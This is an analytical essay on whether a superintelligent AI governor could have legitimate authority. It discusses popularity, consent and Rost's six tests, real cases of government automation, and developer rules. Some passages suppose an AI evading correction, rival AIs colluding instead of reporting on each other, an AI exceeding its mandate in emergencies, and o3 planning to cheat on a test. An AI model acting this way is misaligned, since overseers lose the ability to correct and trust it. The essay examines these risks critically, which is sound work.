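Suppose people initially think the governor is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that a good governor wins a vote 90 per cent of the time, and a bad one wins 20 per cent of the time if it cannot influence public opinion. One victory then raises the probability that the governor is good from 50 per cent to 82 per cent, and a second independent victory raises it to 95 per cent. But if a bad governor can use schools and broadcasts to win 90 per cent of the time as well, the probability stays at 50 per cent however many votes the governor wins.

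Popularity is a circular test of a ruler that can shape public opinion. Approval is evidence of good government only to the extent that a bad government would have failed to get it. A ruler that controls what people hear can make approval uninformative, even if it never uses that control, because an outsider cannot tell whether a vote reflects good government or manipulation. The same problem affects consent. People who agree to a ruler because it taught them to agree have not given the independent permission that consent is supposed to provide.

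The example assumes that the governor's influence is complete, which no experiment supports. Persuasive chatbots have moved people's opinions by several points, and most of the effect faded within months. If a bad governor could win only half of the votes held on its rule, a victory would still raise the probability that the governor was good to 64 per cent. Approval would then be some evidence that the governor was good, though weaker evidence than if it had no influence over voters.

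Human states also shape opinion when they write school curricula, fund broadcasters, put up statues and time good news for elections. If influence by the ruler made approval worthless, no government would ever have had a meaningful mandate. Nobody forms opinions without being influenced, so a more reasonable test is whether people also hear from sources the ruler does not control. In a democracy, an opposition party has money and a reason to publicise the government's failures, parents can contradict the textbook, and foreign journalists report what local ones miss. Where the state has suppressed such sources, outsiders discount its popularity. North Korea reports nearly unanimous support in its elections, but few people abroad think this shows that North Koreans are content.

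Even a well-meaning AI governor would have difficulty proving that its popularity was genuine. It could earn genuine approval by leaving rival sources of information alone, but there would be no foreign journalists to report on it, and everyone who criticised it would do so with its permission.

### Six tests of authority

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, published in April 2026, Rost examines what happens to ordinary checks on power when the ruler is far more capable than the people it rules. Rost uses "cognitive comparability" to mean a rough similarity between their minds, which political theorists have always assumed without saying so. The paper draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research, tries them on existing institutions, and then applies them to a hypothetical superintelligence.

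| Test | Institution used as a comparison | Problem with a far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Computer risk scores in an American sentencing case | People cannot follow its reasons |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its performance |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | Roman dictators | It could get round any correction |
| Non-domination | European Commission | People cannot effectively contest its decisions |
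| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest workable level) | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its success keeps widening its mandate |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system |

The hypothetical AI is much less powerful than an AI governor. It has one defined task, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers, people can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Even so, Rost finds that it fails four of the tests for reasons that better technology would not fix. Better institutional design might solve the problems with subsidiarity and resilience, but Rost argues that solving those with legitimacy and non-domination needs political theory that does not exist yet.

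Checks on human institutions can make up for one another's weaknesses. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can question its governor and choose a different one next time. Rost argues that these checks would fail together under a vastly more capable AI, because each relies on somebody being able to evaluate what the AI does. In a hypothetical case, three overseers each miss a bad decision 20 per cent of the time. All three would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time if they failed independently, but 20 per cent of the time if they missed the same decisions because none of them could understand the subject.

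Rost distinguishes reasoning people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. The sentencing case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), involved the first kind. The company behind the risk score kept its method secret, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score with warnings about its limits. People could have understood the method if the company had disclosed it, but disclosure would not help with a decision that depended on thinking no human could do. Rost expects such decisions to be normal for a superintelligence, because thinking beyond human ability is what would make it a better ruler.

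Rost's conclusion depends heavily on the definition of a "radical" gap in ability, which is one so large that overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to keep the usual checks working. The checks therefore fail almost by definition when the gap is radical. Rost answers a related complaint, that tests borrowed from democratic theory were bound to reject a superintelligence, by showing that these tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That defends the choice of tests, but it doesn't establish how large the gap would have to be before overseers could no longer judge the AI.

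The gap might have to be very large in some areas, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. People who could not devise a water plan can still see whether their taps run. A related paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is less optimistic. It finds qualified support for Rost's thesis in present-day AI regulation, though it attributes some of the strain to ordinary problems such as delays and staff shortages. It points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but that no comparable method exists for inspecting how a machine thinks. This is a strong point when people need to know an AI's intentions before it acts. But much of what a governor does leaves physical results that people can count, provided they control the counting.

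Rost also considers why a superintelligence would accept correction that it could evade. It might value being corrected, but building a system with that value would require solving the alignment problem. Engineers might make evasion impossible, but nobody knows how to do that for such a system. Or the AI might conclude on its own that keeping people's trust helps it govern, though this reason would weaken if it stopped needing their cooperation.

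### What each check would need

Most constitutions combine several checks. Each works only if something it relies on stays outside the ruler's control.

| Check | What has to be independent of the governor |
|---|---|
| Elections | The count, the choice of candidates, and enough schools and media for voters to hear the case against it |
| Courts | The choice of judges, access to records, and people who will enforce a ruling |
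| Audits | The choice of what to measure, the instruments, and publication of the results |
| Free press | Money, distribution, and a way to protect sources |
| Exit | Somewhere else to live, under different rules, and the means to get there |
| Rival AI systems | Their developers, training and computing power |
| Limited mandates | Whoever decides where the mandate ends |

Elections depend on most of the other checks working. Voters can punish only the failures they hear about, and the forty-page complaint form would keep many of those out of the official figures. An auditor could discover the shortage by testing the taps, a newspaper could publish it, and a court could order the governor to release its records. But if the governor ran the only laboratory that tested water, all three would have to rely on the governor's figures.

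Moving away is a less effective way to escape a ruler that governs the whole planet, because people who move still live under it. A few self-governing regions would partly restore the option of leaving, and would let everyone else compare life under the AI with life outside its rule. These regions would need their own food, water and defence, or the AI could make life there as hard as it liked.

A second superintelligence might understand what the first was doing even if people could not. Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives could check one another. But if their developers used the same training methods and data, they might all overlook the same problem, such as the missing wetlands. They might also do better by cooperating than by informing on each other. When two systems disagree about a dam, people have to decide which one to believe. This is still easier than judging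 the plan from scratch, just as a jury can learn from two opposing experts without being able to do either expert's job.

Rost describes three ways that a limited mandate, seemingly the simplest protection, could grow. Legislatures may give the AI more tasks because it did the first one well. In an emergency, the AI may exceed its powers and get permission afterwards. The boundaries of a mandate are also rarely clear, since managing water soon involves decisions about farming, housing and energy. Each extension could be legal, and many might be sensible.

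The European Union's experience suggests that a purely formal objection can be weak. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes think a proposed law should be left to individual countries, the European Commission must review it, but can keep it unchanged. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike, the first time parliaments had reached the threshold. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments did not support it. In Rost's reading, the parliaments succeeded because political conditions already favoured them.

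These checks are all incompatible with having an AI governor. If a court could overturn the AI's decisions or voters could remove it, it would be an administrator rather than a governor, however much of the world it ran. Courts and voters could advise a governor, but they could not overrule or replace it. Consent would be most meaningful before a governor took power, when people could still refuse.

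### Delegations that have already happened

Governments have already given machines some public tasks. These tasks are far smaller than governing, but they are evidence about how people find machines' mistakes and who is held responsible for them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and used automated data-matching to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of 26,000 dollars averaged 1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme could treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she was out of work and demand her benefits back.

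Government lawyers warned in 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme started, that its method of averaging income did not fit the law. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed over 1.7 billion dollars from more than 400,000 people and had collected about 750 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

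The people who received the demands were often the first to know something was wrong, but they had to prove it, sometimes with payslips from years before. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government continued the scheme and did not appeal those rulings, though an appeal might have led to a binding public judgment. In November 2019, as a test case backed by a legal aid office reached the Federal Court, the government conceded and stopped relying on averaging alone.

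Robodebt took more than four years to stop, even though it used simple arithmetic that anyone could check and Australia had courts, journalists, an opposition and an ombudsman. The tribunal identified the error but could not end the scheme by itself, which is discouraging for anyone relying on a single check. The combination eventually worked because the legal aid lawyers and the court did not need the welfare department's permission to act. It also matters that the machine had not taken away anybody's power. It made one mistake easy to repeat hundreds of thousands of times, but officials and ministers made the decisions.

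Albania's "minister" Diella shows that an AI can have a title without the legal power it suggests. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website, e-Albania. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would award all public tenders and make them free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. However, the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" and did not appoint the chatbot to any post.

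Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down that part of the decrees. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court considered Diella a software platform with no legal personality, not a member of the Council of Ministers. In the court's view, AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace officials' legal powers, and public bodies that use it need a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

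Diella therefore has no legal authority, and a year after its appointment it had not taken over procurement. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that, according to the head of the procurement agency, the project was still in development and officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications. The government was still presenting Diella as a minister in November 2026. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a video message in which Diella promoted a reform of public purchasing, but the work it described was mostly helping people use e-Albania, about 20,000 times a day.

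In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella's avatar claimed to have no personal interests. Prosecutors have since charged the director of the state agency that built and runs it, and allege that officials there rigged tenders in return for bribes. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this. The case still weakens the argument that a machine cannot be corrupted because it has no relatives or ambitions, since the people who maintain it have both.

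In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Its announced job is to analyse decisions and give technical advice, which leaves the decisions to ministers. In practice its influence would depend on how often ministers rejected its advice, and whether outsiders could find out. No elected parliament can dismiss the country's ministers, so residents would have little power to challenge a decision, whether it came from a minister or from the system.

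In all three countries, people kept legal responsibility for what the machine did, so these cases are not evidence that anyone could hold a self-governing AI to account. They do suggest that accountability can fail even when a machine is simple enough to understand, if the officials in charge don't want to examine what it does.

### Rules that developers write for their systems

Companies that build advanced AI have begun to write down how their systems should treat power. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic shares the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained power by a fair process,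 whether courts, elections and a free press can check it, and whether they use it openly. Anthropic also writes that giving AI systems high-stakes power that might become irrevocable calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid doing so for now where possible.

The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec state that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour, and that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation or to erode people's participation in civic life. They also forbid the models to adopt goals of their own such as preserving themselves, avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power.

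An AI governor would fit badly with either document. A worldwide referendum might meet Anthropic's requirement for a fair process, but a ruler that no court or voter could remove would fail its requirement for accountability. Each company can also rewrite its own rules, and training a system to follow a rule does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI's o3 kept planning to cheat in most runs of one test after METR told it not to. Someone outside the company would need to be able to check whether a system followed the rules and stop it if it did not.
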